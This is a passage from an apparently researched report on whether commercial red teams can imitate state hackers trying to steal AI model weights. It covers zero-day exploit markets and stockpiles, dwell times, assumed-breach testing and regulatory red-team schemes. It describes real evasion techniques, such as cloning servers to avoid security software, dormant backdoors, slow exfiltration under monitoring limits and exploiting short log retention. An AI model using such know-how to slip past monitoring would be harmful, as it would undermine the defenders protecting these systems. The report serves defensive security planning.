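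The same reasoning also works in reverse, starting from Hagen's count of five campaigns that began with a zero-day and 55 that did not. If the zero-day campaigns were half as likely as the rest to become public, they would make up about 15% of all campaigns, public or not. If they were a tenth as likely, they would make up about 48%, and if they were twice as likely, about 4%. Nobody outside government knows which of these is closest.

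Hagen found that defenders caught zero-day attacks fastest, but he could only measure intrusions that someone detected, so this may not mean that zero-day attacks are easier to detect. Attackers who use a zero-day on thousands of servers in a month will probably attract attention, while those who use one on a single engineer's phone may not, and such targeted attacks would hardly affect his average.

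The percentages also leave out some intrusions that become public. Hagen excludes campaigns when he can't tell how they began, and Mandiant counts only intrusions whose entry it could identify. A stealthy entry is more likely to stay unexplained. Such a count would exclude the theft of Microsoft's signing key and the breach of F5.

The missing operations weren't necessarily exotic. An intrusion that used a guessed password can also go unnoticed for years, and a government may keep quiet about a simple intrusion for diplomatic reasons. As the report summarises them, RAND's interviewees discussed how many operations stayed secret, not how they worked. The counts therefore can't show that exotic methods are rare, but they do show that ordinary ones are common, since each known case happened.

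### The cheapest method that works

Even complete counts would only describe the methods states chose, and a state that can get in with an email has little reason to use anything more expensive. Joyce said the other routes were "easier, less risky, and more productive" than zero-days, which explains why his unit preferred them but doesn't mean it lacked alternatives. Hagen similarly infers that states save zero-days for valuable targets where tricking someone won't work, although his data don't measure how well each target defended itself.

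If this is right, a company that improves its defences changes the methods it will face. Suppose a lab gives every employee a physical security key, so that a stolen password is useless on its own, and installs patches within a day. Most of the ordinary techniques in the counts would no longer work. A criminal would probably move on to an easier victim, but a state that wanted this particular lab's weights would have to try something else.

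Di Tizio and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They took the historical campaigns that exploited five widely used programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and worked out which could have succeeded against companies that updated at different speeds. On their more optimistic assumptions, about 86% could have succeeded against a company that installed every update seven months late, and 22% against one that installed each update immediately. Most ordinary testers would have struggled to reproduce the campaigns in that 22%. The calculation also assumes that attackers would not have changed their methods. A state whose old exploit was blocked could switch to a better one, so the risk to a target it badly wanted would be higher than 22%.

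Stuxnet fits the argument that attackers use the easiest method that works. This malicious program, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so the attackers could not just send an email and work inwards. Removable media can carry an attack into such a network, as The Register noted in its account of Joyce's talk. Di Tizio and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a famous attack that used several unpublished flaws. But parts of the operation were ordinary. Joyce listed removable media among the main ways in, next to email attachments, and a red team with permission can leave a USB stick in a car park. A red team would have found it much harder to reproduce the unpublished flaws and the knowledge of the centrifuges needed to damage them.

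Operation Triangulation, which became public in 2023, affected dozens of senior employees at Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity firm, as SecurityWeek reported. Kaspersky was monitoring its own office Wi-Fi when it noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones. Its investigation lasted more than six months and uncovered spyware installed through multiple zero-days, according to Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026). The attack arrived through iMessage and was "zero-click", meaning the recipient did not have to open or tap anything, according to BleepingComputer's *Coruna iOS exploit framework linked to Triangulation attacks*. Training employees to recognise suspicious messages would not have helped, and a red team limited to ordinary phishing would not have tested this route.

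This also fits the argument, but less conclusively, because nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers tried cheaper methods on Kaspersky first. They may have already had a working iPhone exploit and used it because it was convenient. RAND noted that states can reuse a capability cheaply, so their cheapest method may be one that looks very expensive to a tester.

The later history of the iPhone exploit supports RAND's point. In March 2026 Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. Kaspersky (2026) found that one of the kit's five exploits for the core of the phone's operating system was an updated version of one from Triangulation, and was confident that the same author had written both. The developers had built two of the others after Triangulation became public, so exposure had not stopped their work. The first known user of the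 kit was a customer of a surveillance company, and criminals in China later used it in attacks. By then Apple had patched the flaws from Triangulation, but anyone with the kit could still exploit them on phones without the updates.

Stuxnet and Triangulation are famous because they were exotic, so they can't show how often states use such techniques. Attackers don't always need elaborate methods, even against a target with a large security budget. The SVR got into Microsoft by guessing a password. The easiest method that works depends on the weakest opening the attacker can find.

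### Where testers can stand in for states

Testers can reasonably substitute for a state in searching for that opening. If they reach a lab's weights with a deceptive email and an unpatched server, a state could very likely do the same. They can also stand in for a state during much of what follows entry, because even an intruder with an exotic exploit has to move through the network and copy files. Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its Wi-Fi without having to recognise a zero-day, and a red team could test that kind of monitoring from a phone the client provides.

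Ordinary techniques are a weaker substitute for a state's when the testers fail. RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a lab, and its experts judged that eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A test that uses only ordinary techniques provides little evidence about those eight. The problem is worst for the best-defended labs. The public counts of attack techniques come largely from victims against whom ordinary methods were enough, so they are a poor guide to what a determined state would try after those methods failed.

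## Undisclosed exploits

A zero-day exploit could still breach a lab that has blocked the ordinary techniques, and commercial testers rarely use one. How much this weakens a test depends partly on how easily a private firm could get one and partly on whether the test needs it.

### From a flaw to a working chain

Many software flaws are useless to an attacker because an outsider has no way to reach the faulty code. When a flaw looks promising, a developer first writes a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw can be exploited in at least one version of the program. A dependable exploit takes more work, since the target may run another version or sit on a slow network. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports, based on accounts from people in the trade, that some developers test each combination of version and network about 1,000 times. Once the exploit gets the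 attacker in, a separate program called an implant maintains the access and does the spying.

Attackers often need to exploit several flaws in sequence, known as a chain. In late 2025 Google's threat analysts obtained a chain for a SonicWall appliance that companies use to give staff remote access. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes its three steps. The first flaw let the attacker log in as the built-in administrator, the second let them run commands on the appliance with limited rights, and the third gave them full control.

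Only the third flaw was a zero-day. SonicWall had quietly patched the second in March 2024 and the first in January 2025, so up-to-date appliances would have blocked this chain, and the attacker would have needed another way to reach the third flaw.

### How long a stockpile lasts

A stockpile is a collection of exploits that the owner keeps secret for later use. The most detailed public data on a stockpile come from Ablon and Bogart at RAND, who received information on 207 exploits from a private group they called BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products. The data cover 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

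Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear status to estimate how long an exploit stays secret. They estimated that it takes an average of 6.9 years for someone else to disclose the flaw, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. This average relies on a fitted curve because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended. About a quarter became public within 18 months and half within roughly five years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software clearly predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

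Ablon and Bogart also calculated that, in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. This figure is the median across calendar years for a stockpile of mixed ages, and it includes exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaws the software makers had removed by rewriting their code. It therefore measures something different from the survival data, in which 21% of exploits became public within a year of their discovery.

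Suppose an agency has 50 exploits and adds no more. The table shows how many would still be secret under each measure.

| Time elapsed | If all 50 are new and survive as BUSBY's 127 did | If outsiders find 5.7% of the remaining exploits each year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 40 | 47 |
| Three years | 32 | 42 |
| Five years | 25 | 37 |

The middle column is the better guide for newly found exploits, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 30 exploits for the five-year figure. By either measure, the agency would still have a useful stockpile after five years without adding to it.

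Some of the surviving exploits would no longer work against a lab that installs new versions promptly. The developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said most of their exploits stopped working because the software maker changed the code, often without knowing it contained a security flaw. At least 21 of BUSBY's 207 exploits had stopped working on current versions for this reason. The survival estimates exclude them, so the number of usable exploits would fall faster than the table suggests.

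An agency can also replace exploits it loses. After finding a flaw, BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, although the slowest took 955. Several development teams estimated that finding a flaw took about a month on average. If every search succeeded, one developer could produce about seven exploits a year, and two could more than replace the ten lost in the first year in the middle column. Real searches often fail, but a few skilled people could still maintain a stockpile of this size. The size of the US government's stockpile is secret, but some experts believed it was about as large as BUSBY's, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

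All these figures come from data that end in March 2016, before AI was used to discover flaws. Google has since identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Faster discovery could shorten the useful life of stockpiled exploits, so the 6.9-year figure may no longer hold, but it could also make those exploits easier to replace.

### Prices and known users

Ablon and Bogart estimate that a typical exploit costs about $30,000 in labour, for a developer earning $150,000 a year. This excludes equipment and failed searches. Selling prices were higher because few people could supply a reliable exploit. Around 2016, most exploits in the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Even a full chain of iPhone exploits rarely reached $1 million.

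The top advertised prices have since risen sharply. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers researchers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that requires no action from the victim, and up to $5 million for Android, according to ForkLog. By comparison, Google paid about $17 million in total bug bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog. Another broker, Operation Zero, had earlier offered $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reported. It wanted whole chains of exploits, because a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone.

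These are advertised maximums, and Ablon and Bogart heard that brokers and developers often exaggerate their prices in public. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiled public price lists in early 2026, found much lower prices for exploits of edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet. An attacker who wants a lab's internal files may have more use for one of these exploits than for one that targets an employee's phone.

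A $7 million phone exploit would take up 70% of the $10 million budget in RAND's definition of an OC4 operation, and it would exceed the budget of any OC3 operation. But a state can spread the price over more than one operation. If it used the exploit against 20 targets before anyone noticed, the exploit would cost $350,000 per target.

Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Its analysts attributed 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, with varying confidence. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the breakdown.

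| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of those attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% |

This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. But Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell primarily to nation-states. If all 18 of the vendors' zero-days served governments, states would account for 33 of the 42. Charrier and colleagues linked at least ten of the 15 in the second row to China.

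The count includes only flaws that somebody caught attackers using, and Google didn't attribute 48 of them to any type of attacker. Just over half of the zero-days it attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Most edge devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low.

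States can also steal the material they need to find new flaws. In a 2025 campaign using Brickstorm malware, Chinese espionage groups took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues warn that this could help the groups find flaws in products used by many other organisations. The theft from F5 raises the same concern.

### What the US government keeps

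When an American agency discovers a flaw, telling the software maker protects everyone who uses the product, including the agency's targets. Keeping it secret preserves a way to spy but leaves American users exposed. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the competing interests together.

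Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, described the main considerations in deciding whether to disclose a flaw in 2014, and Ablon and Bogart reprint his list. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway that both a foreign ministry and an American AI lab use. Officials would ask how widely critical systems depend on the gateway and how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw. They would also ask how badly they need the intelligence and whether they could get it another way. They might use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Until then, the lab would remain exposed without its testers knowing.

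One of Daniel's questions was how likely someone else is to discover the flaw. A rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year seems to favour secrecy, since a patch would usually fix a flaw that no one else had found. But Ablon and Bogart note that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much if an adversary could do severe damage.

Ablon and Bogart's data also can't show how often one state finds flaws that another is keeping secret, because they compared BUSBY's exploits only with flaws that became public. Critics of secrecy worry most about rival agencies that never publish what they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection, and Ablon and Bogart acknowledge it. They think the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher than their estimate, because the owners use similar methods, or lower, because each owner needs only a few flaws in any one product.

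The process binds only US agencies. Other governments decide for themselves which flaws to disclose, and China's reporting rule gives its agencies early knowledge of flaws that others have found.

### Why testers rarely use zero-days

A zero-day costs too much for most tests. At the common 2016 prices, buying an exploit would take between half and all of a $100,000 red-team fee. Building one would take about seven weeks, by the estimates above, and might fail. A firm could spread the cost by reusing the exploit on many clients, but each use would give another set of defenders a chance to spot it.

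A red team would probably lose the exploit even if no defender noticed it, because the client pays for a report on how the testers got in. A full report would describe the flaw, and the client would want the software maker to fix it. A state doesn't report to its victim. None of the developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's operation had ever exposed one of their exploits, although customers don't tell them how they use what they buy. So a state may be much less likely than a red team to lose an exploit by using it.

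According to Ablon and Bogart, testers who discover a zero-day at a client's site often disclose it immediately. A testing firm that kept the flaw secret would leave other companies that use the product exposed, perhaps including its own clients, and would have to protect the exploit from thieves.

Theft of red-team tools is a real concern. The SolarWinds hackers stole FireEye's, and the company announced in December 2020 that none of the stolen tools contained zero-day exploits. If they had, the hackers would have gained new ways into other companies' systems. FireEye wanted to reassure its customers, and its statement covered only the stolen tools. Still, the statement suggests that one of the best-known security companies equipped its testers mainly with methods that defenders could already learn about.

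### Private firms that find flaws and build exploits

Several companies sell subscriptions to information about flaws that are not yet public, and Ablon and Bogart report that some subscribers use these vulnerability feeds in penetration tests. A feed is less useful than a stockpile of exploits because the researchers who supply it usually write only a basic proof of concept. The flaws generally also reach the software maker, often with a target of about 90 days.

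Testers also find zero-days themselves. One vulnerability-research company told Ablon and Bogart that its consultants discovered more zero-days than its full-time researchers. A researcher may need a month to set up a complicated business product before searching it for flaws, while a consultant finds it already running at the client's site. Mike Ahmadi, a director at the software company Synopsys, told Information Security Buzz that his team regularly found multiple zero-days when testing systems. He had a commercial interest in saying so. A flaw found in a test also needs further work before it becomes a reliable exploit.

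An AI lab writes much of its own software, such as the programs that connect users to its models or move files between its servers. Few outsiders have examined this code, but the lab can give its testers the source code and let them talk to the engineers. A good commercial team might therefore find more flaws in it than a state's hackers would, unless the hackers had already stolen the code. The lab can also fix those flaws without waiting for another company. A state's stockpile of undisclosed exploits is more useful against products that many organisations share, such as operating systems and remote-access gateways.

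Some private firms build exploits for governments, including Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing its trade secrets and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the US Department of Justice, the stolen material included at least eight exploit components intended only for the US government and selected allies.

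The case shows that a private company can make exploits that a government wants for its own operations, but an AI lab may not be able to hire a red team that uses them. Ablon and Bogart found that buyers of exploits generally demand exclusivity, so a firm with excellent exploits and a testing business may not be free to use those exploits in its tests. One vulnerability-research group told them that exploits brought in only 6 to 7% of its revenue, and that most of the rest came from commercial consulting and selling tools.

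Williams's crime also shows how an exploit can pass from one country's supplier to another country's buyers. Similarly, a suspected Russian espionage group used the Coruna iPhone kit before the Chinese criminals did, according to CSO Online's *Coruna iOS exploit kit moved from spy tool to mass criminal campaign* (2026). Google's researchers did not know how the kit had spread but suspected an active market in second-hand exploits. A lab therefore can't assume that only the state that first paid for an exploit can use it.

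### Granting the access instead

In an assumed-breach test, a lab can give testers the access that a zero-day exploit would have gained them. If the lab worries that a state has an exploit for its remote-access gateway, it can give the testers an administrator account on the gateway and tell only a few people. The testers then try to reach the model weights from there. If they succeed, one secret flaw in another company's product might be enough to expose the weights.

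This makes the test cheaper and may make it more informative. A team that spends its whole contract failing to break into the gateway never tests the defences behind it. Ablon and Bogart concluded in 2017 that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Phones, at least, have become harder to attack since then, but the claim is a good reason for a lab to treat a compromised gateway as a realistic starting point.

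An assumed breach gives the defenders no chance to notice the exploit, which can crash a program, leave odd entries in a log or cause unusual network traffic. A vigilant team might catch a real attacker at this first step, so the test can make the lab look weaker than it is. This effect is probably largest on laptops and servers with good monitoring. The defenders might have missed the exploit anyway on an edge device that can't run detection software.

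An assumed breach can also make the lab look stronger than it is. The testers receive one foothold, but a state may have exploits for several layers of the defence. BUSBY's collection included five exploits for the software that separates virtual machines on a shared server and seven for antivirus products, at least five of which were still secret when the data ended. A tester who starts on an employee's laptop still has to avoid its security software and stay within its virtual machine, while a state might be able to break both.

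The lab could grant further access whenever the testers reach a barrier that a state might break. For example, it could switch off the security software on one laptop, or give the testers control of a server after they have spent a week trying to take it over. The report should record each grant, because the fewer grants a team needs to reach the weights, the more serious the weakness it has exposed.

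The lab could test whether its defenders would notice an exploit by setting up a spare gateway with an old, unpatched version of the software, keeping it off the public internet, and letting the testers attack it with a published exploit. The defenders would then have a real break-in to detect. This is still easier than detecting a zero-day, because security products may already recognise the published exploit, while their makers have no description of an exploit that only its owner has seen.

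## Time and money

State hackers often have a year to use the access they gain from a zero-day, and the money to fund that work. A lab can give its testers an administrator account to stand in for the zero-day, but it is harder to give them a year to use it.

### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first access and their detection. Investigators work it out afterwards by searching logs, files and backups for the earliest trace of the intruder, then counting the days from that trace to detection. If the earliest traces have disappeared, the count starts too late and the figure is too low. The statistics also exclude intruders nobody has detected.

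Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days before an intrusion was detected in the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. In 2015 the median was 146 days, according to SecurityWeek. The 14-day median covers criminals as well as states, and many criminals reveal themselves. A ransomware gang locks the victim's files and demands payment, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A twelve-week test may therefore be less generous than a comparison with the median suggests.

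A median also doesn't reflect how long the longest cases last. If 80 of 100 intrusions are criminal and end within a month, and the other 20 are espionage, the median is the same whether the spies stay for one year or ten.

For espionage alone, Mandiant found a median of 122 days, longer than a twelve-week test. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

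Intrusions lasted longer still in the suspected Chinese campaign that used Brickstorm, a backdoor, or program that lets an intruder return at will. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). This figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's medians. The victims included law firms and technology companies. Dozens of organisations were affected and the attacks dated back at least three years, according to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*.

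The intruders stayed hidden partly by choosing machines that few companies watch. They installed Brickstorm on network appliances and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, and they moved between systems with valid passwords. In at least two cases they cloned important servers, such as those that handle logins, to take files from the copies. They never switched the copies on, so the security software on them never ran. One log shows them deleting a clone 28 minutes after starting to make it.

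At one company, the hackers planted a new version of Brickstorm after the victim had started to investigate. It had a timer set to keep it dormant until a date months ahead, presumably so that it would activate after the investigators had left. A red team could easily write such a timer, but the team's contract might end before the program activated.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has waited even longer. In 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported signs that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. US agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt services such as water, energy and transport in a crisis, so it has little reason to hurry. The case is good evidence of a state's patience, but because some victims were small organisations with limited security,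 it is weaker evidence of how long a state could remain inside a well-monitored AI lab.

RAND goes further, saying that most advanced intruders stay for years before anyone discovers them, which is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's median of 122 days. Mandiant's clients may have caught the less careful spies, or expired logs may have made stays look shorter than they were. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these matters.

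### What an intruder gains by waiting

An attacker who can't get in today may get in after somebody makes a mistake, and Joyce's unit was prepared to wait.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the advantage of watching longer. Suppose a lab makes one serious mistake a year on average, such as leaving a test server open to the internet after moving it. The mistakes happen at random times, and the lab corrects each one within days. A team that watches for twelve weeks has about a 21% chance of being there for at least one mistake. The chance rises to 66% over 393 days and 99% over five years. These are upper limits on the attackers' chance of getting in this way, because they still have to notice the mistake before the lab does.

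Waiting outside the network costs an attacker almost nothing, but waiting inside carries a risk of detection. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching an intruder each month, about half of all intruders would last 13 months and one in twenty would last five years. An intruder who stays that long probably does very little. CISA found that Volt Typhoon showed minimal activity once it had working accounts. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside office hours, when doing so could have triggered an alert.

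Volt Typhoon came back for fresh passwords. A stolen password list slowly loses its value as staff come and go and people change their passwords. In one network, the group probably copied the central database of accounts from three different servers over four years. In another, it copied the database twice in nine months.

A patient intruder can also benefit from changes at the target company. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft in 2021 through a laptop from a company that Microsoft had bought. A red team that tested Microsoft the month before the purchase would have had no reason to look at that laptop.

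Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, according to Mandiant. If an intruder stays for 393 days, the record of the break-in is deleted about 300 days before the intruder leaves. In many Brickstorm cases, investigators could not establish how the intruders had entered. A twelve-week test lasts 84 days, so even a company with 90-day logs still has the record of the testers' entry when the test ends. The company can trace the whole attack and may wrongly conclude that it could do the same after a real intrusion.

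Time matters particularly for stealing model weights because copying them slowly is easier to hide than copying them quickly. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose a lab's monitoring, or a limit of this kind, allows 10 gigabytes a day to leave unnoticed. In twelve weeks, testers could copy 840 gigabytes, less than half of a two-terabyte model. An intruder with 393 days could copy all of it in 200, although the lab might have moved on to a newer model by then. A tight enough limit would stop that intruder too, and the lab can calculate the limit it needs without commissioning a longer test.

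### Person-years and prices

Most commercial tests are much shorter than twelve weeks. Rapid7 surveyed 206 of its engagements from June 2019 to June 2020 and found that clients bought between about 35 and 150 hours of work. In earlier years, contracts tended to be for almost exactly 80 hours. Red teams made up only about 3% of the engagements, and they spent up to a quarter of their time on planning and reconnaissance. In an 80-hour contract, that would be at most 20 hours to learn about an organisation that a state might have studied for years. These figures come from one firm and are several years old, so today's contracts may differ.

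A person-year is the work one person does in a year, and it is useful for comparing efforts of different sizes. Five people working for twelve weeks put in 60 working days each, or 300 in total, which is about 1.2 person-years at 260 working days a year.

Testing firms usually negotiate their fees in private, so the first two costs in the table are based on an assumed price of $2,000 per tester per day. The other budgets come from RAND's definitions. RAND gives the length of OC3 and OC5 operations only as "several months" and "years", so the table's figures of six months and two years are interpretations.

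| Operation | People and time | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test of the kind Rapid7 sold | 80 hours | 0.04 | $20,000 |
| Twelve-week red team | Five people | 1.2 | $600,000 |
| OC3 | Ten people, six months | 5 | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | 100 | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, two years | 2,000 | Up to $1 billion |

An OC4 operation has about 87 times as much labour as the twelve-week test, and an OC5 operation more than 1,700 times as much. The difference in money is smaller, about 17 times for OC4, partly because a testing firm's fee covers offices, training, idle weeks and profit, while RAND's budget figure leaves out whatever the agency built before the operation began. At the assumed price, $10 million would buy a lab about 19 person-years of testing, less than a fifth of an OC4 operation's labour.

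The labour figures probably exaggerate the difference in what the two sides can do. A state has to find out who works on the weights and which servers hold them, while a lab can tell its testers. A state also needs people to hide its involvement and to read what it steals. And 100 people can't work inside one network without somebody noticing. A test with one-eightieth of the labour might find half of the weaknesses or nine-tenths, and nobody has published an experiment that measures the share.

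Published budgets suggest that states can afford operations of this size. At the full $10 million each, the 100 OC4 operations that a top cyber power can run in a year would cost $1 billion. The US Department of Defense's 2020 budget for cyber operations was more than three times that, and RAND says the department allocated another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations if it spent the money on nothing else.

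Labs also have money to spend on testing. A $10 million test would add 5% to the cost of a $200 million training run. A lab that wanted more testing might find it harder to hire enough good people than to pay them.

### What red teams can imitate at a commercial price

*Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025) is a study of companies that sell hacking skills, including testers, makers of hacking tools and hackers for hire. The security consultancy Prism Infosec carried it out in about three months for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Prism approached 294 organisations and interviewed senior staff at 18. It reached no hackers for hire, so the study mostly describes red teams, some of which work inside banks and other companies instead of selling tests to clients.

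Based on testers' accounts of their own work, the study found that red teams invest heavily in research and use threat intelligence to copy real attackers as accurately as possible "within commercial costs". Prism did not measure the testers' skills against any attacker's. It warned that its results were unrepresentative because it conducted few interviews and parts of the market were missing. Only 6% of the organisations it approached took part.

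The interviews are more useful on how price affects quality, since testers had less reason to make themselves look good on that subject. Testers described fierce competition, especially for basic penetration tests, and clients who often couldn't tell a good provider from a bad one and chose the cheaper. Many clients had shrinking security budgets. One interviewee said a buyer can pay very little for an automated scan sold under another name, or pay for a proper team that behaves like an adversary.

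Clients also influence which tools the testers develop. Interviewees said that research on attacking macOS, Linux and phones lagged well behind research on Windows, mostly because few clients asked for it. This could be a problem for AI labs, which train their models largely on Linux servers. A state that wants a model's weights can pay for Linux tools whether or not there is a market for them, while a testing firm needs enough other clients to want the same tools, or has to charge the lab for developing them.

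### Tests under financial regulators

Banks undergo some of the most demanding authorised tests because regulators require or strongly encourage them. DSIT's interviewees said regulation was the main reason clients bought offensive testing.

The Bank of England runs Britain's scheme, CBEST, with the country's two other financial regulators. The scheme had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The bank being tested and its regulators first agree which services the test should cover, such as payments. A threat-intelligence firm then works out who might attack the bank and how. The testers turn this research into attack plans and try them on the bank's live systems. Finally, the bank agrees to a plan for fixing what they found.

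TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, follows a similar sequence. The test runs without the defenders knowing, except for a small control team inside the company that can stop it. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made this kind of threat-led testing mandatory at least every three years for financial companies that their regulators select. The act's technical standards require at least twelve weeks of active red teaming, followed by an exercise in which testers and defenders go through the attack together. Twelve weeks is long by commercial standards, but a company that does only the minimum has a red team attacking it about 8% of the time.

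The latest CBEST findings came out in January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that the tests "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", and reports that weak patching and identity controls stood out. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* calls CBEST a highly effective tool that mirrors realistic attackers. The Bank has an interest in saying so, but the basic weaknesses suggest that CBEST does find openings that a state could use. A bank with those weaknesses should install its patches before it seeks a longer test.

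### SILENTSHIELD

An exercise by CISA came closer to a state's pace. In early 2023, its red team attacked an unnamed civilian federal agency in an assessment called SILENTSHIELD. According to CISA, such assessments begin without notice and simulate a long state operation, partly to measure how long an attacker could stay inside. The team then works with the defenders to improve their methods. SILENTSHIELD took eight months in all, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024).

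CISA's red team used ordinary methods to break into a federal agency. The team got in through an unpatched web server and then used phishing to reach the agency's Windows network, according to a summary in thenote.app's *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization*. It took full control of that network and moved from there into an outside organisation.

ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reported that the testers stayed on the agency's network for five months and then told its security team themselves. That is longer than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage. Five months is also a minimum for how long they could have gone undetected, because they ended the secret phase. The defenders might otherwise have found them the next week or not for another year.

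The agency had too few controls to prevent or detect the attack, and it collected, kept and analysed logs poorly. ITPro also reported that bureaucracy and scattered teams had held back the defenders. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* added that the agency had not divided its network well enough, which makes it easier for an intruder to move around.

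A twelve-week test would probably have revealed many of the same faults. The extra time was more useful as a test of the defenders, who noticed nothing in five months. A company that runs only short tests can still believe that its analysts would have caught the intruders eventually.

The exercise shows that authorized testers can stay in a network undetected for a long time using ordinary methods. It is weaker evidence about commercial firms, since CISA's testers work for a government and don't have to earn a fee from each assessment. It was also a single test of an agency with poor monitoring, and a lab that watched its network closely might have caught the same team within a week.

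### Continuous red teaming

A lab can pay a firm to keep attacking it all year, or employ its own red team, instead of having an annual test. Several of DSIT's interviewees thought the market was moving this way. They said a long relationship lets testers follow a client's systems as they change and notice which products deserve more research. Continuous testing also gives testing firms a regular income, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. Cost had slowed the change, and many clients weren't sure how to fit continuous testing into their work.

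Some of what firms sell under this name is automated scanning with a person checking the results. Interviewees in early 2025 said automated attack tools had often disappointed clients, some of whom had gone back to human consultants. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but a scanner that checks for open servers every night still does only part of a red team's job.

Continuous testing gives testers more time to wait for a mistake. One tester working all year takes slightly less labour than five testers working for twelve weeks. But in the earlier example, where a lab makes one serious mistake a year, the lone tester would have a 63% chance of being present for at least one mistake, compared with 21% for the team. The team, however, would be better at a long attack that needs several skills at once. A lab that can afford both could keep a small permanent team and bring in a larger one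 every year or so.

A state's long stay inside a lab's systems is harder to imitate. Once testers find a way in, they are supposed to report it, and the lab will want to close it, whereas a state would keep quiet and come back. If the lab left the hole open for a year so that its testers could behave like a state, real attackers could use it too.

The lab can get around some of this by fixing the hole and letting the testers keep a harmless backdoor they installed through it. They might log in for one day a month, look around and leave. FireEye's intruders also stayed away for days at a time. A year of this takes twelve working days, or $24,000 at the price assumed above. If nobody has found the backdoor by then, the lab has learned that one can go unnoticed for a year, which even a large twelve-week test could not have shown.

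A lab could test its logs just as cheaply. The testers finish an ordinary attack, say nothing for four months, and then give the defenders one clue, such as the name of a compromised server. The defenders have to work out how the testers entered and what they took. If the lab keeps its logs for only 90 days, the defenders will probably fail.

These exercises need a few senior people who can keep a secret for a year and defenders who don't get used to being tested. Analysts who know that a red team is always somewhere in the network may assume a strange login belongs to the testers and ignore it. The lab has to give them a quick way to check whether it does, and they have to get an honest answer, even if that ends a test that has been running for ten months.

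## What the law lets a tester do

The owner's consent is a tester's only dependable legal protection, and an owner can consent only to attacks on what it controls. Testers can legally leave a backdoor in a lab's network for a year only if the lab has agreed to it, and they could go to prison for putting the same program on a supplier's server without the supplier's consent. DSIT's study defines a red team partly as a firm that works only where the systems' owners have requested and authorised it.

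### American law

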